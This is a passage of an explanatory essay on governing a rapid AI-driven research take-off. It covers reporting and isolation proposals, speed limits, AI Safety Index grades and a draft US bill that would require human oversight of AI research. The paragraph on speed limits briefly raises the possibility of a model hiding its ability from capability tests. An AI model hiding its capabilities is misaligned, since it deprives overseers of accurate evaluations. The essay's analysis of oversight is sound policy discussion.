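| Future of Life Institute | Monitoring and control of internal models; tests of AI research ability; parts of the grades for safety frameworks and strategy | Privacy, watermarks, military use, safety benchmarks, whistleblower protection and most public reporting |

Chan and colleagues group their proposals for governments under reporting, steering and preparation. Companies would report how they decide to use a new model more widely inside the company and what incidents their internal models have caused. They would also report how they divide research spending between staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Economists lacked these spending figures when they tried to estimate the returns to research effort.

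Governments could try to steer a take-off by requiring companies to run some AI research systems on isolated networks. They could prepare for one by writing emergency plans and using AI to speed up their own work. Much of this preparation would be worthwhile even if AI advanced slowly, so it's a less specific measure of readiness for a take-off than the reporting is.

Chan and colleagues would apply the strictest reporting and auditing rules to companies at the frontier of AI research ability or above some threshold. If Byrnes is right, these rules might not cover the small team that matters most until very late. They would still fit the large laboratories well. Two of the people who proposed them, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, work at companies that could publish these figures before any law requires it.

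Ord offers his list only as examples of what laws, industry practice or company policy might impose. The monthly speed limit relates most directly to how long reviews take. If reviews take three months and a generation represents six months of progress at today's pace, the limit should be at most twice today's pace. But someone would have to measure ability every month. Models also improve in jumps, so a laboratory could break the limit on release day after months without apparent progress. A compulsory pause at a set level of ability handles jumps better, provided a model can't hide its ability from the tests.

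For the *AI Safety Index*, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The companies did worst on existential safety, the area closest to take-off, where none got above a D+. Existential safety hardly affects the ranking, because the overall scores are close to a plain average of the six areas. With a plain average, Anthropic could have scored zero for existential safety and still come first.

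The general indicators have some relevance to take-off. Protection for whistleblowers, for example, may determine whether outsiders learn that a laboratory has dropped its reviews. But a company could score well on privacy, watermarks and public reporting without any way to control faster research. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* also notes that the scores don't certify how safely a company's models behave in use.

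The method has other limits. The grades are based largely on public documents and company disclosures, and four of the nine companies didn't answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A careful but secretive company would therefore get a poor grade, and would lose further marks for not answering the survey, which is itself one of the indicators. The reviewers chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much take-off counted. Some reviewers also campaign for stricter rules, and a different panel might have been more lenient.

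Mistral, the French company that came last, objected that the framework doesn't suit how it develops AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify, so it can't control them afterwards as a closed company can. This objection is reasonable for some indicators but has little to do with take-off, because an open developer can still measure how much AI speeds up its own research.

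The comments on each company are more useful than the grades. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. It found no data from xAI on how well its models can do AI research. It advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before staff used it widely. The index covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, before OpenAI tightened its rules on internal use for GPT-6 Astra.

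Some of these criteria may become law in the United States. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. The bill would let CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

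The draft has its own timing problem, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If progress ran at twice today's pace, that delay would allow what now takes three years, and at ten times the pace, what now takes fifteen. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt development, so until the other measures took effect, the government could stop a project but couldn't set a speed limit for it.
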